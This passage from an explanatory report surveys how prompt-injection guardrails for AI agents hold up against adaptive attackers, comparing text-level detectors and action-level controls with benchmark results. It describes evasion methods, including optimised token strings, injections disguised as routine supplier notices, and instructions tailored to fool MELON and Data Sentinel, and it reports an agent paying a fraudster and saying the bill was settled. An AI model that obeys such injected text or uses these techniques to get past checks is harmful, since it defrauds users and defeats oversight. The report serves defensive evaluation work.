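Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes a larger example. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and extract a secret from it. All 6,000 attempts failed, so the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 0.05%. This is a good result, but at a rate of 0.05%, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The 6,000 emails were probably not independent, since people tend to try the same well-known tricks, so they are weaker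 evidence than 6,000 different attacks would be.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic ran Shade against Opus 4.5 as it operated a computer through the screen. With extended reasoning on, no attack succeeded, even when Shade had 200 attempts at each goal, and VentureBeat reported this as "complete resistance". The success rates that Anthropic reports for computer use within 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 goals. With no successes on 14 goals, the upper bound on the success rate is about 20%.

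Gray Swan then supplied a stronger attacker, and Anthropic ran the test again. This attacker achieved 78.6% of the goals within 200 attempts against the same model, still with extended reasoning. The rule of three applied only to attackers in the first test, so this result does not contradict it. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the second test used simplified scenarios in which the agent always encountered the injection.

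### What a sound report contains

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew and could access. Evaluators should report whether the attacker had the model's parameters, its output probabilities or only its replies. They should separately report whether the attacker knew which guardrail was in place and could see how it responded. Tuning an attack on an unprotected model and then running it once against the guarded one is a much weaker test than tuning it with the guardrail running.

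The budget should cover attempts per scenario, computing power and, for human attackers, hours and some indication of skill. The report also has to make clear what the success rate is a percentage of. In Anthropic's November 2025 post on its browser extension, the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the success rate for Opus 4.5 with new safeguards was 1.4%. That rate is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be much higher.

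Tests should report clean utility alongside the attack success rate, because a guardrail that blocks everything has a perfect security score. False alarms matter for the same reason, and the rarer attacks are, the more false alarms there are for each real one. Suppose the small firm receives 10,000 emails a year, two of which are attacks. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages will stop about 100 of them. The owner then sees about 50 false alarms for each real attack and may well start approving everything.

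Finally, a test report should explain how the testers decided that an attack had succeeded, and whether anyone checked those decisions. Code can verify that money has moved, but many tests rely on a language model as judge. Anthropic used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to grade attacks on its browser extension and acknowledged that it might count some failed attacks as successful. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced this grader with a programmatic check. A faulty judge distorts an adaptive test more than a static one, because the attacker keeps refining whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge is easier to fool than the agent, the attacker will learn to fool the judge. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

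### Loose uses of "adaptive"

Many test reports use the word "adaptive" without describing a loop in which the attacker learns from earlier attempts. Anthropic used it for the "Best-of-N" attacker in its browser tests, which tries and combines many techniques already known to work. In the version for Opus 4.6, the attacker produced ten different attack texts per scenario. That is a broader test than a single fixed wording, but it does not by itself mean that the attacker used the results of earlier texts to improve later ones.

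*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses "adaptive" mainly to describe the defence, a text-level guardrail against jailbreaks. The guardrail compares each incoming prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and with summaries of 30 research papers on how jailbreaks work, then compares the model's answer with about 900 harmful answers. It also searches the web for new examples. If a jailbreak gets past the first check but the second catches it, the guardrail adds that prompt to its collection. Starting with an empty collection, it detected 3% of jailbreaks, rising to 80% after about 90 examples.

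This is useful against criminals who reuse each other's texts. In the main test, the guardrail detected 93.9% of jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, an old model with weak protection of its own. But much of that test used attacks already covered by the 30 papers, which include those that introduced GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, four of the ten or so attacks tested. The guardrail detected every attack built from fixed templates, but only between 70% and 77% of attacks from PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting its prompt. Even PAIR adapted its prompts to the target model and not to the guardrail. The guardrail also flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, a Meta detector that caught fewer attacks.

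Chang and colleagues ran two tests against what they call adaptive adversaries. In the first, they added five standard injections to the end of the jailbreaks to confuse the language model that does the checking. Detection ranged from 85.9% to 93.1%. They chose the injections in advance and did not revise them, so this was a static test by the usual definition.

The second test did contain a loop, in which a language model replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds and received the guardrail's score for similarity to known jailbreaks after each round. It stopped when the score fell below the threshold. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 evaded the similarity check, 48 also got past the comparison with the research papers, and 20 (1.4%) produced a harmful answer. Without rewording, 4.9% of the prompts had produced one.

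Chang and colleagues suggest that the rewording may have removed the features that made the jailbreaks work. That is plausible, but it shows a weakness in the attack. A competent adaptive attacker keeps the original prompt whenever the new version does worse, so it can't end up below 4.9%. This attacker couldn't do that because its score measured only similarity, one component of the guardrail, and not whether the jailbreak worked. A stronger test would have scored each version against the whole guardrail and the target model together, and kept the best.

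## Do guardrails that recognise malicious text hold up?

Text-level guardrails have done badly against attackers who adapt, and researchers have broken every main type. Some still make attacks harder, and a recent one kept the attack success rate below 10%, though in a test its own designers ran.

### How text-level guardrails work

The simplest methods change the prompt and leave the model as it is. Suppose the small firm's assistant fetches a supplier's email. With Spotlighting, the software adds markers that separate the owner's words from the supplier's, and the prompt includes an explanation of the markers. With sandwiching, the software repeats the owner's request after the email, so that the model reads it last before acting.

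StruQ and Meta SecAlign change the model itself, by training it on ordinary tasks with an injection inserted into the data so that it learns to respond as if the injection weren't there. Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, learns from pairs of responses, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The designers generate the injections from templates or by optimisation, and hope the model will learn to ignore other injections too.

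Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. Each gives an email a score between 0 and 1, and the software withholds the email if the score is above a threshold, such as 0.5. Google's Model Armor does the same job, but its design is proprietary.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel gives the email to a second model trained to be especially sensitive to injections, with an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. The software treats the email as safe if the model repeats the key and otherwise rejects it, because something in the email has probably diverted the model.

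MELON runs the assistant twice, first normally and then with the owner's request replaced by a request to summarise whatever the tools returned. A summary doesn't require a payment, so if the assistant tries to make the same payment in both runs, the instruction to pay probably came from the invoice, not the owner. MELON then flags the invoice as an attack.

### An early test on small models

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight guardrails: Protect AI's detector, a general language model used as a detector, a filter for garbled text, three changes to the prompt (including sandwiching), a step that paraphrases incoming text, and further training. The attacker had white-box access to the agent and the guardrail, and used GCG or a related algorithm to add an optimised string of tokens to each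 malicious instruction.

To get past a detector, the string had to fool two models at once. Zhan and colleagues therefore had the algorithm minimise a weighted sum:

α × L_attack + (1 − α) × L_detect.

L_attack is low when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, and L_detect is low when the detector is likely to label the text harmless. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. If the two models split text into different tokens, the algorithm alternates between the two goals instead.

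More than half of the adaptive attacks succeeded against each guardrail. Protect AI's detector caught 61% of the original injections but only 1% to 10% of the optimised ones, depending on the agent. The filter for garbled text caught 65% of GCG's strings because they look like gibberish. When Zhan and colleagues switched to an algorithm that produces more natural wording, the filter caught only 1%. With this filter protecting the weaker of the two agents, 24% of attacks using ordinary GCG strings succeeded, compared with 76% of those using the more natural wording.

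Without a guardrail, the other agent followed only 9% of the original injections. An adaptive attack on the guarded agent therefore succeeded far more often than the original attack on the unguarded one.

These results have limits. Both agents ran on small models that are long out of date, there were only 100 test cases, and few real attackers have the parameters of both the model and the detector. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how well the agents did their tasks when not under attack, or test guardrails in combination.

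### Twelve guardrails and stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues used larger models and measured how well the models performed when not under attack. For most of the guardrails, they gave the attacker no access to the model's internals. Their paper appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

The researchers could run eight of the twelve guardrails on AgentDojo, and attacked these with a search algorithm and human contestants. They used 80 scenarios from the Slack, travel and office settings, leaving out the banking setting because they thought it less realistic for today's agents. In each round of the search, a language model wrote eight attacks. A second model rated each result from 1 to 10, and the first model used the ratings and the agent's output to write the next eight. The limit was 800 attempts per scenario.

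The other four guardrails were tested outside AgentDojo. The main attacker was a model trained by reinforcement learning, which was given the methods section of the paper describing the guardrail. Two of the guardrails, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

The table shows the results of the search for two models on AgentDojo. The static attack is the benchmark's standard message. The adaptive rates are the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 attempts succeeded.

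| Guardrail | Clean utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
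| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues quote a 1% success rate for static attacks against prompt-based guardrails. That figure came from running Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, which let through only 5% of these attacks by itself. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped even against the static attack. Meta SecAlign's designers had reported a static rate of 2%, and the adaptive search raised it to 96%. Adding PIGuard to Meta SecAlign lowered the adaptive rate to 64%, so layers can help, but clean utility also fell from 73% to 38%.

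GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The static attack never succeeded against it, even without a guardrail, so a firm that ran only that test would have concluded that the model needed no guardrail. But the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no guardrail and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the lower success rates too, but they didn't test this. They also note that results vary a lot between runs of the search, so small differences between guardrails mean little.

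The competition for human attackers had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them that a guardrail might be running. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search algorithm attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The human result was higher partly because it combined the successes of many contestants. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

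Most individual submissions failed, and MELON made success much rarer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, although this covers only one scenario. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with Spotlighting than without it (44% against 29%), and the same was true of PromptGuard (24% against 9%). Contestants may have reused texts that had already worked on the other version of the challenge, so this doesn't show that these two guardrails do harm, but it is hard to reconcile with a large benefit.

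### How the attacks got through

Successful attacks on sandwiching often presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the malicious step appears to be part of the request. Sandwiching may also weaken as documents get longer. In *MINE* (2026), which tests a rival guardrail, an adaptive attack on sandwiching succeeded 16% of the time with short documents and 40% with long ones.

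Most attacks on the trained models imitated system-level instructions. Against StruQ, these attacks made the model output the attacker's chosen phrase in every case tested. This fits Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's finding that models infer a passage's source more from its style than from its tags. A model trained to ignore one set of injections may still follow text that sounds official in some other way.

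Nasr and colleagues point out that image-recognition researchers had the same problem. Training on a fixed set of attacks didn't protect their models. Training helped when an algorithm kept producing new attacks against the model as it learned, but only against the kinds of attack used in training.

*SecPO* (2026) applies this idea to language models. Its developers report success rates for adaptive attacks about a tenth of those with Meta SecAlign's training method, with almost no change in average scores on six general benchmarks. These results are encouraging, but the developers chose the attacks as well as the defence. They also trained the larger of their two models on injections generated with the smaller one, so the training attacks did not adapt to the larger model as it learned.

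Data Sentinel failed because an attacker could redefine the task without stopping the second model from repeating the key. For example, Nasr and colleagues got a model to sort messages into spam and normal mail when it had been told to judge whether they were positive or negative. The guardrail detected none of these attacks, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

Keeping MELON's design secret gave it little protection. Without information about how MELON works, the search reached a 76% success rate on Llama 3.3 70B by coming across texts that triggered the tool call in the first run but not in the second. Once the attacking model had information about the design, it wrote texts whose instructions applied only when the agent wasn't summarising, and the rate rose to 95%. Part of MELON's protection therefore depended on attackers not knowing its design, which is the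 situation Kerckhoffs warned about.

### When an attack looks like ordinary business

The attacks that got past detectors often read like routine business messages, such as a note about company policy or a request to confirm a contact. A detector might learn to block messages that tell the assistant to ignore its instructions, since honest suppliers rarely write that, but it can't block every message about new bank details, because suppliers do change banks. A fraudulent notice may have the same wording as a real one.

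Total variation distance (TV), which came up earlier in the argument about separating instructions from data, also limits what any detector can do. Here it measures how far the attacker's messages differ from honest ones. For any detector that judges a message by its text,

share of attacks caught − share of honest messages flagged ≤ TV.

If TV is 0.5 and the firm can tolerate false alarms on 1% of honest messages, the best possible detector catches 51% of the attacks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest messages.

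The attacker can also lower TV by making the attack more like honest mail, which makes detection harder. The text still has to make the agent do something it otherwise wouldn't, which limits how ordinary it can be. But if the agent's job is to act on what it reads, as when it handles invoices, a very ordinary message may be enough.

Real detectors also do worse than this limit. Protect AI's detector and PIGuard each cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's clean utility from 74% to 39%. A small firm's assistant might then fail every day at many jobs it could otherwise do, in return for stopping some attacks. PIGuard resisted the search better than the other detectors, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that this advantage would remain if someone adjusted PIGuard to produce an acceptable number of false alarms.

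A guardrail can also look secure because it throws away the text. *MINE* reports tests in which a model had to answer questions about documents that contained injections. With MELON in place, few attacks succeeded, but the model answered only 9.8% of the questions correctly on short documents and 0.9% on long ones, because MELON had discarded the documents the model needed.

### Were the attackers too strong?

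A real fraudster rarely gets 800 attempts at one firm, or sees a detector's score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues had both advantages in their search, and they refined each attack for a single scenario. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider it unlikely that an attacker would have full knowledge of the user's task and the agent's responses in practice. Their "realistic" attacker knows neither the task nor the guardrail, cannot see what the agent does, and has to write an attack that works in many situations.

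But the search usually needed far fewer than 800 attempts. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took between 13 and 46 attempts, depending on the guardrail. Anyone can also download several of these detectors, test attacks on them privately and see the scores. The human contestants succeeded even without scores. CAISI had already found that attacks developed on one set of tasks often work on others, so an attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the owner will ask the agent to do.

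Most criminals don't adapt very much. Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth having as one layer of protection, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. How much they add depends on the attack and the model. He and colleagues found that a classic injection, which tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no guardrail, so a detector could add little there. A message that pretended to come from the user succeeded 33% of the time without a guardrail, 20% with PromptGuard and 1.4% with PIGuard. But PIGuard again lowered clean utility, from 58% to 35%.

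PromptArmor, which asks a general language model to find and remove injected instructions, did better on both counts. It reduced the success rate of the impersonation attack to 0.5% and left clean utility at 54%. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model. In its set of new attacks, 7.5% succeeded against both PromptArmor and a detector based on the small DeBERTa model, but utility was 90% with PromptArmor and 40% with the detector. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only 40 cases, so 7.5% would be three successes. Using a capable general model as the detector seems to preserve more utility than using a small classifier. But when He and colleagues let an attacker adapt to PromptArmor, the success rate rose to 30% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41% on Llama 3.3 70B.

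Repeated attacks have also defeated other guardrails of this kind. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine guarded configurations, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every guardrail that relied on the guarded model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before delivery, held up, letting no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can catch a password more easily than the bookkeeper's diagnosis, which an assistant could reveal in many different ways.

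### Checking why the agent acts

AttriGuard, the guardrail that He and colleagues designed, tries to determine whether the agent would have made the same tool call without the email's influence, rather than whether the email is malicious.

When the agent proposes a tool call, the software pauses it. A second language model rewrites the outside text to make it less commanding and tries to keep the facts. It turns structured data into plain sentences and rewrites instructions as reports of what the text says. At the strictest setting, it also weakens claims that some step is necessary. The agent then runs again with the same history of actions and the rewritten text. If it makes the same call, the software allows it. If it calls the same tool with different details, another language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request. If it doesn't call that tool, the software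 blocks the original call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

Suppose an email tells the assistant to send the customer list to an auditor before paying an invoice. AttriGuard rewrites the email so that it only reports that someone wants the list sent to an auditor. If the assistant no longer tries to send the list after reading this version, AttriGuard blocks the original call. It is partly an action-level guardrail, since it controls tool calls. But it depends on how language models rewrite and respond to the attacker's text, so it has the same kind of weakness as a detector. He et al. acknowledge that it is not provably robust.

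In static tests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against any of four models. With no attack present, the guarded agent completed 67% of tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, up from 58% without the guardrail, and 54% on Llama 3.3 70B, down from 60%. The extra run raised the average task time on Gemini from 11 seconds to 32. *CausalArmor*, a guardrail built on a similar idea, addresses a more general version of this problem. Many guardrails process all outside text even when there is no sign of an attack, which makes the agent slower and less useful.

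For the adaptive test, He and colleagues modified Nasr and colleagues' search method and gave the attacking model a description of AttriGuard and a record of which calls it had blocked. With up to 200 attempts on each of 61 scenarios, the attack succeeded in four scenarios (6.56%) on Gemini 2.5 Flash and six (9.84%) on Llama 3.3 70B. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini didn't increase the success rate against AttriGuard, while the rate against MELON rose from 82% to 90%. Because there were so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for AttriGuard's Gemini result runs from about 3% to 16%, but even 16% is well below the rates for the other guardrails in the same test.

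One reason for caution about how far this result applies is that He and colleagues used the strictest rewriting setting for the adaptive test but a milder one for their main tests. The clean utility figures above are therefore not for the setting that resisted the adaptive attacks. The difference may be small. On GPT-4.1 mini, the strictest setting reduced clean utility from 71% to 68%.

The other reason matters more for the small firm. All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a website. Doing so can be a sensible part of many tasks, so the attacker only had to mention that more information was available there. The agent still made the call after the text was rewritten, and AttriGuard allowed it.

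He and colleagues had also removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack scenarios because they fell outside what AttriGuard is meant to prevent. In some of these, the user lets outside content completely determine an action, such as by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list that a stranger can edit. An owner who asks the assistant to pay an invoice using the bank details printed on it does much the same. If those details are false, the assistant will probably make the same payment after AttriGuard rewrites the invoice, because the rewriting is supposed to preserve account numbers. AttriGuard could therefore let the fraudulent payment through, even if it would stop an invoice from making the assistant leak files.

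### What independent testing would add

Designers of a guardrail usually want it to pass their own tests, and even if they attack it honestly, they may miss weaknesses they haven't thought of. Much of the later evidence comes from designers of rival guardrails, who have an incentive to show that existing ones fail. *CounterSteer* (2026), for instance, reports that an automated attacker called AutoDojo overcame every prompt-based guardrail, while the paper's own guardrail reduced the attacker's success to about a quarter of the unguarded rate.

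How often attacks on a guardrail succeed can depend heavily on the attacker. Against Meta SecAlign, an adaptive attack by He and colleagues succeeded in 25% of scenarios within 200 attempts, while one by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96% within 800. Half of Nasr and colleagues' successes came within 37 attempts, by which point they had broken about 48% of their scenarios, so the larger budget can't explain the gap. The two teams used different scenarios, which may account for some of it, but Nasr and colleagues probably also had a stronger attack on this guardrail. The two teams' results on MELON were close. A low attack success rate against AttriGuard could therefore mean that it is hard to break, or that this attacker was poor at breaking it.

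*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) also found that the results depended on the attacker, using the 80 scenarios from Nasr and colleagues' study. An existing automated attack succeeded in two scenarios, and giving it more turns didn't seem to help. A new attack succeeded in six with only 25 queries. Attackers also did better when they used stronger models or could see the defending model's reasoning. A vendor who tested only the weaker attack could truthfully report an attack success rate of 2.5%.

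Independent testers could make results comparable by using the same attackers, budgets and scenarios for every guardrail. They could also bring in skilled human attackers, who did better than the search algorithm in Nasr and colleagues' study and whom He and colleagues didn't use. For AttriGuard, testers should measure clean utility and resistance to adaptive attacks at the same setting, and report the excluded scenarios separately. He and colleagues have released their code, so others can run these tests.

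Narisetty and colleagues have written a protocol for others to use in testing action-level guardrails, and much of it would also work for guardrails that recognise malicious text. The attacker knows the guardrail's rules and optimises attacks against the running system. Testers report how much useful work the agent still does, how much delay the guardrail adds and how often it asks the user for approval.

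People connected to a guardrail can still test it independently. Chawin Sitawarin helped design StruQ and Sander Schulhoff wrote a guide to sandwiching, and both worked on the study that broke these two guardrails. Nasr and colleagues encourage designers to attack their own guardrails by hand, since designers are often best placed to find the weaknesses. They also encourage designers to release their guardrails in a form that other people can easily attack.

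## Do guardrails that limit the agent's actions hold up?

Action-level guardrails have kept attack success rates low in adaptive tests so far, including one in which the same attacker often got past text-level guardrails. But these tests were weaker than the ones that broke text-level guardrails, and the most secure designs stop agents from doing much of their ordinary work.

Each of these guardrails puts software between the model and its tools. The model proposes a tool call, and the software runs it or refuses. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to the "reference monitor" that James Anderson described in 1972, a program that checks every action against a policy. The monitor should be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to verify.

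The hard part is deciding which actions to allow. The right choice depends on the task, and the assistant often learns what the task involves from the same emails that might contain an attack.

### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail in which a language model writes new rules for each task. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on details of the call, such as the recipient or the amount. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

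When the small firm's owner asks the assistant to pay last week's invoices, the rule-writing model receives only that request and the list of tools. Its rules might let the assistant only search last week's mail and open attachments. An injected instruction to send the customer list to a stranger then fails, because no rule allows the assistant to send mail.

At this stage the assistant can't pay anyone either, so Progent updates the rules as the work proceeds. After a tool call, the rule-writing model first decides whether the rules might need to change, without seeing what the tool returned. If they might, it reads the result and proposes new rules. An attacker's text could influence this proposal, so a separate program, called a solver, compares the old and new rules by logic alone. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only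 if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

Suppose the assistant opens the invoice with false bank details, and the rule-writing model generates a rule allowing a payment of £1,840 to the account printed on it. The solver detects that the rule would allow something new, so Progent prompts the owner for approval. He sees a familiar supplier, a plausible amount and an account number he doesn't know by heart. Progent has stopped the payment from going through without his approval, but it doesn't show him whose account it is. Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent checks the contents of a tool call and not where they came from.

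Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on GPT-4o. In that test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the rules to simulate a careless user. This disabled the solver's protection, so the 1.0% depended partly on the rule-writing model not proposing dangerous rules. The initial rules alone, written before the agent had read anything, reduced the rate to 2.5%.

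### Plans made before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models. A planning model sees the owner's request but none of the emails, and writes a short program. For the invoices, the program might search last week's mail, extract an amount and an account number from each attachment, and make the payments. A second, quarantined model reads the attachments and fills in the values, but has no access to tools. An injected request to send out the customer list has no effect, because the program has no step for it and the quarantined model can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this design as a version of Willison's earlier "Dual LLM" pattern.

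The attacker can still change the values, including the account number. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a policy before every tool call. A policy might require that account numbers come from the owner or the firm's address book. Such a policy would stop the fraudulent payment, but it would also block the first payment to a genuine new supplier.

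DRIFT also has a language model plan the agent's actions in advance. But during the task it relies on a model again, which works much like a detector and judges whether the next action follows the plan and whether something the agent has read conflicts with the user's request.

### Labels on data

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the model combines data, the labels combine too. Suppose the owner and the bookkeeper may read the customer list, and the owner and a supplier may read the supplier's email. Only people on both lists may read a text based on both documents:

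{owner, bookkeeper} ∩ {owner, supplier} = {owner}.

A result counts as untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted. Software then stops the agent from taking consequential actions based on untrusted data and from sending information to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

If these policies were applied in the simplest way, the assistant could do little after reading one stranger's email, because everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The assistant can then forward three emails to the bookkeeper without reading them. If the owner wants a summary, a separate model with no tools writes one and puts it in another variable.

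Sometimes the main model needs information from an email to choose the next step. It can then send a question to the separate model and restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, too little for an injection, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it. But if the question is whether an invoice is due and the assistant pays whenever the answer is yes, a fraudster who writes the invoice controls the decision to pay.

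In Costa and colleagues' tests, FIDES with suitable policies stopped all of AgentDojo's static attacks, not counting two injections they considered outside the policies' scope. Without policy checks, some attacks got through.

*ROPE* (2026) applies a similar idea to fewer values. It tracks the origin of each sensitive value in a tool call, such as a payee, and blocks the call if that value came from untrusted content rather than the user.

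### One attacker, ten guardrails

Nasr and colleagues' attacks broke twelve guardrails, none of them action-level. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six text-level and four action-level guardrails against the same inexpensive attacker.

In AutoDojo, the attacker can place text in something the agent will read, but doesn't know which guardrail is running or what the user will ask for. It learns only how many times each text succeeded, as a fraudster could by counting the payments that arrive. In each round, AutoDojo gives a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) the five best attempts so far, and the model writes a possible explanation of why they did better than the others, then a new attempt. After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the best text. The same text has to work for every user task that involves the document containing it.

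The main tests used 389 scenarios from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. Ma and colleagues left out the office setting because its long documents often kept agents from completing either the user's task or the attacker's. The table shows results for two of the five main models. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

| Guardrail | Kind | Clean utility, GPT-4o-mini | Static attack, GPT-4o-mini | Adaptive attack, GPT-4o-mini | Clean utility, DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Adaptive attack, DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
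|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 89.5% | 16.5% |
| Reminder | Text | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 89.5% | 5.9% |
| Spotlighting | Text | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 75.4% | 13.4% |
| PromptGuard | Text | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 89.5% | 16.5% |
| PIGuard | Text | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 45.6% | 10.5% |
| Protect AI | Text | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% | 7.2% |
| DataFilter | Text | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 91.2% | 14.7% |
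| Progent | Action | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 78.9% | 4.6% |
| DRIFT | Action | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| CaMeL | Action | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.6% | 0.5% |
| ROPE | Action | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 73.7% | 1.5% |

(Reminder puts a warning before each tool result. DataFilter is a language model trained to remove injected instructions.)

One of the attacks that got past PIGuard resembled the small firm's case. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker controlled part of the bill. PIGuard removed most of the static attack, which addressed the assistant directly, but it let through AutoDojo's version, which looked like part of the bill. That version added a small fee and a notice that the payee's account had changed. The agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

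On all five models, the adaptive attack succeeded against DRIFT more than twice as often as the static attack, but never more than 9.0% of the time. Ma and colleagues suggest that guardrails are easier to beat when they rely on a language model's judgement during the task. CaMeL did best, with the adaptive attack succeeding between 0% and 1.8% of the time. All of CaMeL's failures were in the travel setting. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) attributes an earlier CaMeL failure in that setting to AgentDojo's scoring, which counted an attack as successful because the agent quoted a hotel review word for word. Some of the failures here may have the same cause.

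In several rows, the adaptive attack did worse than the static one because AutoDojo starts from existing attacks but reports only the new texts it writes. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher figure in each row is the better guide.

Six rounds is a small budget, although doubling it raised the success rate against PIGuard only from 28.0% to 30.8%. Progent and DRIFT both rely on a helper model. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against one helper model and measured the results with another, which may also have made the figures for Progent and DRIFT too low. A different automated attacker with the same budget also did better than AutoDojo against DRIFT.

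Attack success also depends on the agent's model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive attack succeeded in only 1.8% of scenarios with no guardrail at all, so we can learn little about the guardrails from the low rates on that model. In a separate test on a stronger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard stopped every static attack but let through 8.2% of the adaptive ones. Ma and colleagues didn't test an action-level guardrail on that model.

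AutoDojo isn't an independent test of ROPE, because four of ROPE's five designers also worked on AutoDojo. However, two of those four had also helped design PIGuard and DRIFT, and AutoDojo exposed weaknesses in both.

### Vague requests

An agent is more exposed to attack when the user leaves more of the decision to outside text. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups, from most to least precise. In the first, the user names the action and all its details, such as a new home address. In the second, the user names the action but the details are in a document, as when the user asks the agent to pay an invoice. In the third, the user asks for something like "do everything on my to-do list", and the list determines which actions the agent takes.

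With no guardrail, static attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of the most precise scenarios, 63.9% of those with open details and 87.5% of the vaguest. PIGuard stopped all of these static attacks, but adaptive attacks still succeeded, again more often in the vaguer scenarios (17.3%, 31.1% and 54.2%). When the user has asked the agent to follow a list, an attacker can add an item to it without writing the kind of command to the assistant that a detector looks for.

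Progent, DRIFT and ROPE mostly avoided this pattern. On the three models that Ma and colleagues discuss most fully, attacks succeeded in at most 11% of scenarios in every group, with one exception. Adaptive attacks against Progent on DeepSeek-v4-Flash succeeded in five of the 24 vaguest scenarios (20.8%). With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 40%.

Part of this protection comes from the agent not doing the user's task. Given a vague request, Progent and DRIFT often allow only tools that read data, since nothing in the request calls for making a payment or sending a message. The agent can then safely open a to-do list, for example, but can't carry out the tasks on it unless the guardrail later allows more actions.

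In AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the pattern appeared in coding and shopping but not in everyday assistance, where attacks on an unguarded GPT-4o-mini succeeded in more than 66% of scenarios in every group.

### Attacks written for the guardrail

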